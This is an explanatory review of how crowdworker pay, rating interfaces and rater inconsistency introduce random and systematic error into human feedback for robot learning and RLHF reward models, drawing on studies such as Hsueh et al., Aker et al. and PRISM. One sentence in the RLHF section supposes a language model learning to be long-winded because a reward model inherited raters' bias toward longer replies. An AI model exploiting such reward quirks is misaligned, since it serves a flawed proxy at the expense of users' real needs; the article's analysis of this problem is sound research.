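# How crowdworker pay and interface precision affect human feedback to learning systems

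## Human teaching signals, crowdwork and two sources of error

In interactive machine learning, a system learns from repeated exchanges with a person. The person might label photographs, rate or correct something the system has just done, or demonstrate the task while the system records. Anything the person provides for the system to learn from is called a teaching signal. A project can need thousands of these signals, so researchers and companies often buy them from crowdworkers, people recruited through an online platform to do small tasks for pay.

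Some of the answers will be wrong. Workers paid a fixed sum per task earn more by hurrying, and even careful workers may find that the interface gives them no way to enter what they mean. The two kinds of error look alike in the labels but need different fixes.

### Four ways to teach a robot

Cui, Koppol and colleagues' 2021 survey, *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, uses a warehouse robot that restocks shelves as its running example. The robot learns from people how to recognize and handle objects. The survey divides this teaching into four kinds, which come from *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, a study by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons from the same year.

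In *showing*, the teacher demonstrates the right output, for example by guiding the arm as it puts a box on the shelf. In *categorizing*, the teacher picks from a fixed set of labels, for example by giving one rating to the robot's whole attempt to shelve an item. In *sorting*, the teacher puts options in order, such as possible places for an item, or chooses the better of two grasps. In *evaluating*, the teacher gives feedback on parts of what the robot does, for example by adjusting the grip before the object slips or marking which stretch of a movement was good.

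The four differ greatly in how many answers they allow, and Koppol and colleagues give a formula for each. For a movement with ten steps and four possible robot moves at each step, the formulas give the following numbers of possible answers.

| Kind | What the teacher does | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstrates all ten steps | 4^10 = 1,048,576 |
| Categorizing | Gives the movement a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 2 |
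| Sorting | Picks the better of two movements | 2 |
| Sorting | Puts four movements in order | 4! = 24 |
| Evaluating | Marks each step as good or bad | 2^10 = 1,024 |

These numbers limit how much one answer can teach. Cui and colleagues measure teaching value as information gain, the expected drop in the system's uncertainty about its parameters after it receives the answer. A choice between two buttons can supply at most one bit of information, and a full demonstration in this example can supply at most 20. Mistakes reduce the information an answer carries. If both buttons are equally likely to be right and the teacher presses the wrong one a tenth of the time, the answer carries only about half a bit. Earlier calculations of which kind of teaching is most informative left out this loss because they assumed a teacher who answers perfectly.

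### From the kind of teaching to what the robot learns

Cui and colleagues describe how the kind of teaching affects the training data, and how the data in turn affects what the system learns. The kind of teaching affects the data directly by limiting the form an answer can take. A thumbs-up, for example, cannot specify the angle of a grip. It also affects the data through the teacher, because some kinds of teaching are more tiring or confusing than others, and a teacher who struggles may give worse or fewer answers.

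One of their cases involves both routes. The robot displays two equally bad grasps, and the teacher has to say which is better. The teacher has trouble choosing, and either answer contains no information about how the robot should hold the object.

Errors in the data, the amount of data and its variety all affect learning. For example, a robot that has only seen tins in good light may fail with bags in the dark. Developers can test the system on its training examples, on new examples of the same kind, and on markedly different ones.

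Koppol and colleagues recruited 150 workers on Prolific and kept 144 after discarding partial and duplicate entries. Half of them worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with captions for photographs. Everyone tried all four kinds of teaching, with five questions for each. Both groups rated evaluating as the hardest and most frustrating, and they took longest over it. Showing was among the easiest, even though it allows the most answers. The researchers guess that people take mental shortcuts instead of considering every possible flight path before pressing a key.

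Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, since slow reactions are a sign of mental load. Their reaction times did not match their ratings. In the caption task, they reacted fastest while evaluating, which they had rated hardest. The researchers suspect that the longer task gave people more chances to respond to the circle.

The experiment measured effort, time, confidence and usability, but did not train a learner on the answers. Cui and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no existing work had directly studied how such differences affect what a system learns. They could point to a good deal of older research that associated heavier workloads with worse performance. That research makes the link plausible, but it doesn't show that a robot will stock shelves badly because its teachers used a tiring interface.

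### Two claims about noise

In this literature, noise means error in the labels. Cui and colleagues claim that crowdworkers may supply poor data because they have an incentive to maximize their earnings, possibly at the expense of thoughtful labels. They add that well-meaning teachers can also produce noise, for reasons such as how much precision the interface allows.

The survey makes each claim in one sentence with one citation, to Hsueh and colleagues (2009) on crowdworkers and Aker and colleagues (2012) on interfaces. It does not report how large either effect is. That is normal for a survey of this breadth, but anyone who repeats the claims is relying on those two older studies for evidence.

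A piece rate pays a fixed amount for each completed task, however long it takes, so workers can earn more per hour by working faster. A worker who gets five cents per photograph earns $6 an hour by spending 30 seconds on each, and $12 an hour by spending 15. Unless somebody checks the labels, conscience is the worker's only reason not to rush.

The claim about interfaces concerns granularity, which is how finely an answer format divides the possible responses. Suppose a robot places a box two centimetres to the left of its target. A teacher who can only give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down must call this a success or a failure. Neither is quite accurate, and however careful the teacher is, the data won't show that the box was off by two centimetres. Paying the teacher more would not fix this, and a finer scale would do little to improve feedback from a worker who isn't looking at the screen.

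### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Buyers of labels commonly put the same question to several people and combine the answers. Whether that works depends on the kind of error.

Random error varies from answer to answer and tends to cancel when many answers are averaged. Suppose a robot's placement of a box deserves 70 points out of 100, and workers' ratings scatter around 70 with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 25 independent ratings will typically miss by about 4 points, and the average of 100 ratings by about 2. Systematic error shifts answers in the same direction. If the rating slider starts at 50 and hurried workers barely move it, the average may settle at 60, and adding a thousand similar workers would not correct it. The expected squared error of an average of n independent ratings is b² + σ²/n, where b is the systematic error and σ is the standard deviation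 of the random error, so collecting more ratings reduces only the second term.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for judgments of AI output. They add that bias can remain after averaging, even when workers judge independently, if enough of them are biased in the same direction.

Haste and coarse interfaces can each cause both random and systematic error. In a hypothetical task, 100 workers each choose the better of two grasps, which is shown on the right of the screen. Sixty work carefully, and 42 of them choose correctly. The other 40 are in a hurry. If they click at random, about 20 of them choose correctly, so about 62 answers are correct and the majority is right. If all 40 click the left button because the mouse is already there, only 42 answers are correct and the majority is wrong.

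Agreement is how often different people give the same answer to the same question. If four of five workers say that a photograph contains a tin of soup, agreement is fairly good. High agreement doesn't guarantee quality, though people often read it that way, because five workers who all click the left button without looking agree perfectly. Test-retest consistency is how closely one person's answers match when the same question is repeated, and a worker who always clicks left does well on that too.

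A gold question, which has a known answer and is mixed in with the others, can catch such a worker. For example, one photograph among a hundred unlabelled ones might plainly show a tin of soup. A worker who calls it a bag of rice was probably not looking. The method needs questions that have a right answer, so it is hard to use for matters of taste.

### Comparisons, reward models and RLHF

Much of the feedback that people give to language models is at least partly a matter of taste. It often takes the form of a preference comparison, a judgment of which of two outputs or behaviours is better. A music producer who trains AI systems on the side told CBS News, in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, that he might get two versions of the same lyric and give feedback on them, which would be a preference comparison if he marked one as better.

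A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to score the behaviour of another system. After many comparisons of lyrics, for example, it can assign a score to a lyric that no person has rated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

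where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as they can.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such a model to train another system. For a language model, developers first fine-tune it on chosen examples of good replies. They then collect comparisons of its outputs and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

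A systematic error in workers' choices can carry through to the language model, because training doesn't distinguish choices based on quality from choices made to finish early. If hurried workers tend to pick the longer reply, the reward model will score long replies higher, and the language model will learn to be long-winded.

### Where the workers come from

For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known place to find crowdworkers. It started in late 2005, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026). Kauffman relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job and later helped to organize its workers. Amazon named the platform after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside.

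Amazon Mechanical Turk's unit of work was the Human Intelligence Task (HIT), a single self-contained question with a stated reward. Customers, known as requesters, wrote the questions and could set a time limit. The platform's *FAQs* told workers that the requester had 30 days to approve the answer and pay for it, or could reject it as wrong or careless. The requester could also add a bonus, usually for particularly good work. Because the piece rate was paid only on approval, a worker who rushed risked earning nothing.

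The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that jobs on the platform included labelling data, transcribing recordings and answering surveys, and that most paid a few cents each. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries but never said how many were still active near the end. It stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026. In late August it announced the closure in a banner, but only a fraction of workers saw it, and most of the workers Kauffman came across heard the news from one another. The platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) state that its workers are also no longer available through Amazon's own labelling tools.

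Koppol and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, which is still operating. Ekaterina Damer and Phelim Bradley, then doctoral researchers at Oxford and Sheffield, launched it in April 2014 because they were frustrated by how hard it was to get good data, according to Oxford University Innovation (2017), whose incubator programme it went through. Prolific served mainly academics at first but now also supplies AI developers, and experts make up 30% of its participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*.

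Specialist firms have taken over much of the work of training AI. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reports that AI laboratories now prefer vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Another firm, Mercor, has more than 100,000 freelancers, including physicians and winemakers, and CBS News put typical pay there at $20 to $200 an hour. The laboratories still need ordinary judgments. Anthropic stated in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

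Much of the evidence on how pay and task design affect crowdworkers comes from Mechanical Turk, which no longer exists, so nobody can rerun those experiments with the same pool of workers and the same rules for approval and rejection. The results about interfaces probably apply to other workers better than the results about pay do. A two-button scale is as coarse for a physician as it was for a Mechanical Turk worker, but a bonus of a few cents, which could double the reward for a task on Mechanical Turk, would mean very little to someone earning $100 an hour.

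## Running a pilot to find where the errors come from

A payment scheme or rating scale that worked on Mechanical Turk may fail with other workers on another task, so it is worth testing a labelling job on a small batch before paying for all of it. This pilot can count bad labels and, with some extra questions, help show whether workers made little effort, found the question hard or unclear, had no settled opinion, or used an interface that distorted their answers.

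Buyers who guess at the cause of errors may punish workers who aren't at fault. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research on managers who treated all low agreement as worker error and refused to pay large numbers of people. Widespread disagreement is more likely to mean that the instructions or the data leave the answer open. If so, new workers will disagree too.

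*BeaverTails* (2023) collected safety labels for language-model answers from 70 full-time crowdworkers. The crowdworkers and researchers disagreed about when an answer to a harmful prompt counts as harmless, and the researchers attributed this to overly simple criteria. Over two months of almost daily discussion, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

### Five tests and their blind spots

Easy gold questions are a good test of effort. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of AI responses were, and included some pairs of identical responses. Anyone who calls those different probably isn't reading. A few such questions are enough to expose guessing. If each has two possible answers, a worker who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, while a careful worker who gets one in 20 wrong on average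 has about a 99% chance.

Easy gold questions can't show whether workers understand the difficult cases. This problem came up in the pilots for *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowdworkers argue over their answers. Filtering workers on gold questions was ineffective because it didn't teach them the rules of a complex task, so the researchers switched to a quiz that explained the rules along the way and dismissed workers who kept failing.

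The Cicero team had found a clue in the time per item, which showed that many workers were rushing through the training. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019) threw out results from workers who took less than a few seconds per question, which is too little time to read it. Above that cutoff, times are harder to interpret, because experienced workers are also fast and a long gap between two submissions may be a break. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) therefore ignored gaps of under one minute or over 20 minutes, and still warned that its timings might be inaccurate.

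Very few researchers check test-retest consistency by asking the same worker a question again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found it reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing. One researcher they interviewed responded, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done."

How consistent people are depends on the question. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), someone who sorted news articles by topic twice reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Preferences seem to be less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days. They favoured the same reply 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 59% of the time when they had called it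 slightly better. The 59% represents 17 of 29 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

Careful annotators can also be inconsistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but often chose different labels. Much the same functions appeared both times, but they started one step apart, which looks more like a problem with the categories than haste.

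Retesting can even cause the problem it is meant to detect. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retesting can make people careless, distracted and less strict as they tire.

A researcher can test whether a question's wording affects workers' answers by rewording it without changing its meaning. But the test relies on the researcher's judgment that the two wordings mean the same thing, and a worker may reasonably disagree.

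Changing the order of the options exposes workers who favour one side of the screen. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* showed people some pairs again, much later and with the options swapped. No rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. A larger shift could have come from either the new order or the delay, so a pilot should also repeat some items in the original order.

The same study shows why it helps to look at consistency and agreement together. Each person's ratings were stable, but different people agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning (alpha = 0.33). They were probably paying attention but had different ideas of what "similar" meant, which stricter checks on effort wouldn't have changed.

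A pilot can also test the form of the answer, which these tests barely cover, by asking for the same judgment in two forms. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots at a time, rate each conversation on a slider and also rank the four. The highest-rated conversation was ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. People gave both answers in the same sitting, so changes of opinion over time can't explain much of the mismatch. The mismatch doesn't show which form is closer to what people think.

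No single test identifies a cause, but combinations of results can narrow it down.

| Pattern in the pilot | Most likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast answers and mistakes on easy gold questions | Low effort | Pay, checks or recruitment |
| Easy gold questions right, but workers split on particular items | Hard or unclear question | Instructions, categories or the items themselves |
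| Easy gold questions right, but the same worker's answers change on repeats | No settled opinion, or a borderline item | Allow "no preference", or give the label less weight |
| Answers stable on plain repeats, but different when the order or form changes | Interface | Layout or form of answer |

### Political blogs at four cents a label

Cui and colleagues base their claim about crowdworkers on *Data Quality from Crowdsourcing* by Hsueh, Melville and Sindhwani (2009). The three IBM researchers wanted to train a classifier to recognize sentiment in political blogs. They cut posts from the 2008 US presidential campaign into four-sentence snippets that mentioned either Obama or McCain, and asked people whether each snippet was positive, negative, both or neutral about the candidate.

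Three experts at IBM labelled 36 snippets. On Mechanical Turk, 25 workers labelled 100 snippets for four cents a label, with five workers labelling each snippet. All 25 had approval rates above 95% on earlier tasks. They spent an average of 40 seconds on a snippet, while the experts reported taking two minutes.

| Question | Agreement among experts | Agreement among crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the snippet relevant to the campaign? | 77.8% | 81.0% |
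| Does it express a sentiment at all? | 86.1% | 81.8% |
| Does it support or oppose the candidate, or neither? | 76.8% | 47.2% |
| Is it positive or negative? | 94.9% | 61.9% |
| Which of the four sentiments does it express? | 70.4% | 35.3% |

The 35.3% is barely above chance. Two people who never looked at the snippets, but used each of the four labels as often as the experts did, would agree about 33% of the time. But the crowdworkers agreed slightly more than the experts did on whether a snippet was relevant, so they can't all have been clicking at random.

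The workers had a reason to hurry, since they earned $3.60 an hour at 40 seconds a snippet and would have earned $1.20 at the experts' pace. But Hsueh and colleagues did not vary the pay, so their study cannot show that the incentive caused the errors. The crowdworkers also had less training, and the snippets were full of sarcasm, which made even the experts confuse negative with neutral. Rushed readers and untrained readers would both tend to spot the topic but miss the irony. The researchers write only that such workers usually lack specific training and may not be highly invested in the quality of their labels. To test the effect of pay, they would have had to randomly assign workers to different pay rates.

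They did find that errors were concentrated in certain workers. Their noise score measures how often a worker departs from the "gold standard" label, with a small correction for chance. Statistical methods for estimating each worker's error rates build on the same idea. The noisiest fifth of workers disagreed with the gold standard 70% of the time. But the gold standard was the workers' majority vote, so someone who caught a joke the others missed would count as noisy.

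A separate score measures how ambiguous a snippet is. Each positive or negative label adds one point to its category, a neutral label adds half a point to neutral, and "both" adds half a point each to positive and negative. If s is the snippet's total, s_max is the largest total in the collection, and θ is each category's share of the total, then

ambiguity = (s / s_max) × (−Σ θ log θ).

The second bracket is the entropy, which is zero when all the points are in one category and grows as they spread out. If the largest total in a collection is five and logarithms are to base 2, a snippet with four positive labels and one negative scores 0.72, and one with three positive and two negative scores 0.97. The researchers sensibly wanted three positive labels out of three to count as less certain than five out of five, but their formula scores both as zero.

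They also combined the two measures into a "confusion" score, which multiplies a snippet's ambiguity by a weight based on the noise scores of the workers who labelled it. Workers who agreed with the majority on that snippet add less to the weight. About 12% of snippets had tied votes. Before the researchers removed these, only the noise score identified reliable labels well, but afterwards the confusion score worked best.

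To see whether cleaner labels make a better classifier, they ranked the labelled data by each score, split it into quarters and trained a classifier on each quarter. The table gives accuracy, with AUC in brackets. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive snippet above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Ranked by | Best quarter | Next best | Next worst | Worst quarter |
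|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.6% (0.688) | 74.4% (0.588) | 74.4% (0.512) | 79.5% (0.441) |
| Ambiguity | 84.2% (0.715) | 78.9% (0.618) | 68.4% (0.624) | 84.2% (0.691) |
| Confusion | 82.5% (0.831) | 82.5% (0.762) | 80.0% (0.814) | 80.0% (0.645) |

Hsueh and colleagues conclude that performance generally falls as quality falls, and that the best quarter of the data does about as well as the full set, which gave 84.5%. The second finding would help anyone on a budget, but the test set was only 7.5% of 504 snippets, or about 38, so the gap between 84.6% and 79.5% is two snippets. The AUC falls more steadily with noise, but negative snippets far outnumbered positive ones, so the AUC depends on how the classifier ranked a handful of examples.

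### One greeting, three scores

Hsueh and colleagues compared workers with one another, while *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares each person's answers with that same person's other answers. It starts from a finding that goes back to 1964 that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that when they are asked again months later, their answers may be almost unrelated to the first ones. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

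Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 people. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

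In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, reply and chatbot were identical across ratings. One person said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The authors classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In four cases the person had apparently misread the reply or misunderstood the task, and in one they seemed to hold a real but unsettled view.

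The authors acknowledge that these labels are interpretations. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a reason to care about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk unsurprisingly ended up in that category. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 25 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

The interface may explain some of the swings. PRISM showed people up to four replies to their opening message. They rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number, and the highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation. So a greeting might get 100 when it was the best of four and 10 when the person wanted to talk to a different chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the reply but not the replies shown beside it. Kirk and colleagues had already conceded that a slider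 adds some noise within each person's ratings because it demands more thought than a ranking.

PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the authors judged to make the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs show the difference between random and systematic error. One pair asked how to look for weaknesses in an app. The ratings had large gaps for 22% of people, but the gaps went in both directions, and the averages were almost equal at 48 and 49. The other pair asked how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously. A similar share of people (24%) had large gaps, but the averages were 80 and 65, so collecting more ratings would not have removed the effect of the wording. One person rated the two versions 100 and 0. The two versions may not be equivalent, though, since one mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions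 maximizing power output.

People with above-median inconsistency were also more lenient, giving harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent people flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This is a serious problem if you assume that careless answers cancel out. But the scale itself could produce part of the pattern, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter of this kind may therefore favour strict raters over careful ones. Removing people at random would also flip some close verdicts.

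The flips also don't show that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent people improves a reward model. Finding out would require training one reward model on all the ratings and another on the filtered ones, then testing both on judgments not used in the filtering.

A simpler explanation for the inconsistencies is that people weren't paying attention. The authors reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that they vary with wording and content. This is a good argument against blaming a few bad workers, but it is less convincing against selective inattention, since someone can pass every check and still not bother to think about how to score a greeting. The rating is useless for training either way, but the remedy is to remove greetings from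 the task rather than replace the worker.

Consistency tests also miss differences in how workers interpret a question, as long as each worker sticks to one interpretation. One worker may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will pass if they answer repeated questions the same way. To detect these differences, researchers have to ask some of the workers in the pilot what they thought the question meant.

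### Screening workers by agreement

After a pilot, researchers can choose to keep only the workers who agree with them. Two influential RLHF projects from 2022 took opposite views on whether to do this.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful output. According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the test compared candidates' judgments with the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, and scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

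Anthropic largely did without such a filter. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing and banned only a few whose data was very poor. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI would also be better judges of its answers, and writing was easier to check. They also hoped that a large, varied set of labels would be as useful as a smaller, carefully filtered one. They later found that their researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which they called poor.

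It isn't obvious that screening would have helped. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that workers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, and that researchers agreed with one another no more often than that. Leaving out the workers with poorer agreement did not help. Stiennon et al. attributed much of the noise to difficult, subjective comparisons.

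Coyne argues that the choice should depend on the purpose of the workers' feedback. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. For that purpose, a worker who disagrees with the researchers is making a mistake, so it makes sense to screen by agreement. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so a disagreement might be information that the researchers lacked. If the aim is to learn what a community finds offensive, removing people who disagree with the researchers excludes some of the views the study is meant to collect.

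## Choosing the form of answer: buttons, scales, comparisons and free text

Workers can judge a chatbot's reply by clicking one of two buttons, moving a slider, ranking it against other replies or writing a comment. These forms differ in how much workers can express and how easily careless workers can fake an answer.

### Radio buttons against text boxes

Cui and colleagues' claim about interface precision rests on *Assessing Crowdsourcing Quality through Objective Tasks* by Aker, El-Haj and colleagues (2012). The researchers gave Mechanical Turk workers either ten maths problems or ten general-knowledge questions. One maths problem was to work out how many firemen arrive in six trucks that carry nine each. Some workers chose from four options with radio buttons, and others typed the answer into a box. The researchers also varied the pay (about $4, $8 or $10 an hour) and the workers' country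 (the US or India), which made 12 runs for each kind of question, with 25 workers in each. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of ten.

| Country and hourly pay | Maths, buttons | Maths, typed | General knowledge, buttons | General knowledge, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, $4 | 9.88 | 9.28 | 9.25 | 9.32 |
| US, $8 | 9.64 | 9.28 | 9.30 | 8.88 |
| US, $10 | 9.44 | 9.40 | 9.07 | 9.00 |
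| India, $4 | 8.30 | 8.24 | 8.23 | 8.12 |
| India, $8 | 9.16 | 8.52 | 7.69 | 9.40 |
| India, $10 | 9.80 | 9.44 | 9.42 | 9.29 |

On maths, workers scored higher with buttons than with typing in all six comparisons, and significantly higher in three (the US at $4 and $8, and India at $10). On general knowledge, the only significant difference was among Indian workers at $8, who scored higher with typing. That result depends on the run with the lowest score in the experiment, 7.69, so it may reflect one bad batch of workers.

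Higher scores with buttons may not reflect more careful work, because workers can also guess correctly from four options. Someone who clicks at random gets an average of 2.5 questions out of ten right, while someone who types random numbers gets almost none. Workers who typed their answers missed about one maths question in ten. Guessing those answers from four options would have raised their average score by about 0.24 of a question, compared with the actual gap of 0.34 between the two forms. Options also help people catch mistakes. A worker who wrongly counts 53 firemen probably won't find 53 on the list and will count again.

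Aker and colleagues attributed the wrong maths answers to small imprecision rather than complete failure, and suggested using typed maths questions to filter out imprecise workers. So they blamed the workers for the imprecision, whereas Cui and colleagues cite the study as evidence of noise caused by how much precision the interface allows. If anything, the results point the other way, since people made more mistakes with a text box, which allows any answer.

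The study also provides little evidence about teaching an agent, because every question had one right answer, workers could give it in either form, and nobody trained a system on the results. It is still reasonable to worry that some interfaces are too coarse to express the right answer, but supporting that concern requires better evidence than this study provides.

The pay results are more consistent. All six significant differences between pay levels were among Indian workers, and all favoured higher pay. Their average on typed maths questions, for example, rose from 8.24 at $4 to 9.44 at $10. Aker and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, including a study by Mason and Watts, in which higher pay increased the amount of work but not its quality. Pay made no significant difference to the US workers, who were already getting more than nine questions right at $4 and had little room to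 improve. They scored significantly higher than the Indian workers in two general-knowledge comparisons, at $4 and $8, but not at $10.

Of 48 comparisons between runs that differed in one respect, 12 looked significant, while chance alone would have produced two or three. However, the researchers used paired tests, which assume that each worker in one run has a counterpart in the other. The US and Indian workers, at least, were different people, so it is somewhat uncertain exactly which results are significant.

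### How fine a scale is worth having

The cost of a coarse scale is easy to estimate. Suppose the steps on a scale have width d and each person picks the step nearest to their opinion. The rounding error can fall anywhere between −d/2 and d/2. If every value in that range is equally likely, the error has a variance of d²/12 and a standard deviation of d/√12. A person's own ratings of the same thing also vary, with a standard deviation s. The total error is then roughly

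√(s² + d²/12).

The table applies this to a 100-point scale for an inconsistent person, whose ratings vary by 21 points, and a consistent one, whose ratings vary by 5.

| Levels on the scale | Step width | Total error, inconsistent person | Total error, consistent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 21.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 21.8 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 25.5 | 15.3 |

For the inconsistent person, going from 100 levels to five raises the error only from 21 points to about 22, and two buttons raise it to about 25. The person in PRISM who rated one greeting 10, 50 and 100 was even less consistent. For the consistent person, two buttons triple the error. Finer scales therefore help only when people are consistent enough to use them, so it makes sense to check consistency by repeating some questions in the pilot before building a slider.

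The formula treats rounding as random error, but the error can become systematic when workers' opinions vary little. Suppose a reply deserves 55 points and workers can give only a thumbs-up, which counts as 75, or a thumbs-down, which counts as 25. If their opinions have a standard deviation of 21 points, about 59% give a thumbs-up and the average is 54.7. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, 95% give a thumbs-up and the average is about 73. Asking more people won't help, because nearly everyone rounds up. The less consistent workers produce a more accurate average because their split vote shows that the reply is borderline. This works only near the middle of the scale. For a reply that deserves 90, the same workers would average about 74.

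### Ratings or comparisons

People also use rating scales differently, so a strict worker's three may mean the same as a generous worker's four. Preference comparisons avoid this problem, and people often assume they are more reliable for that reason, but two studies that measured their reliability disagree.

For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had university students judge 800 machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Another 14 saw them in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". Both groups judged some items twice. The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each model to improve a translation system. The last row gives BLEU, which measures overlap with a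 human translation. The system scored 27.0 before this training.

| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Consistency when the same person repeats an item (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease, as the students rated it (10 is very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Reward model's correlation with the edits a translation needs (more negative is better) | −0.22 | −0.13 |
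| BLEU after training | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The students found comparisons slightly easier than ratings and repeated them more consistently, although the difference in consistency was not statistically significant. Agreement between students was almost the same for both. The researchers corrected for strict and generous raters by subtracting each student's average rating and dividing by their standard deviation, which raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. They had no similar correction for comparisons. Ratings also produced a better reward model and better translations, but this may be partly because there were more of them, since 800 translations make 800 ratings and only 400 pairs.

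Kreutzer and colleagues also tried keeping only the most self-consistent students, which bears on the question Ghafouri and colleagues left open. Agreement on ratings rose to 0.51 with the best eight of the 16, and agreement on comparisons rose to 0.39 with the best five of the 14. The reward model trained on ratings improved only a little, from −0.22 to −0.23, and the translations didn't improve at all. The reward model trained on comparisons got slightly worse. There were so few students that losing some of their opinions may have offset the gain in consistency.

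*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Fifteen experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways, scoring them from one to five and comparing pairs, with ties allowed, on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The researchers turned each expert's answers into rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

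This design is better for isolating the effect of the form of answer, because the same experts gave both ratings and comparisons. It also took a lot of work, since each expert gave 250 ratings but made 3,060 comparisons. The researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal, so quantity can't fully explain it. However, a five-point scale leaves many of the 50 paintings tied, and comparisons can separate them.

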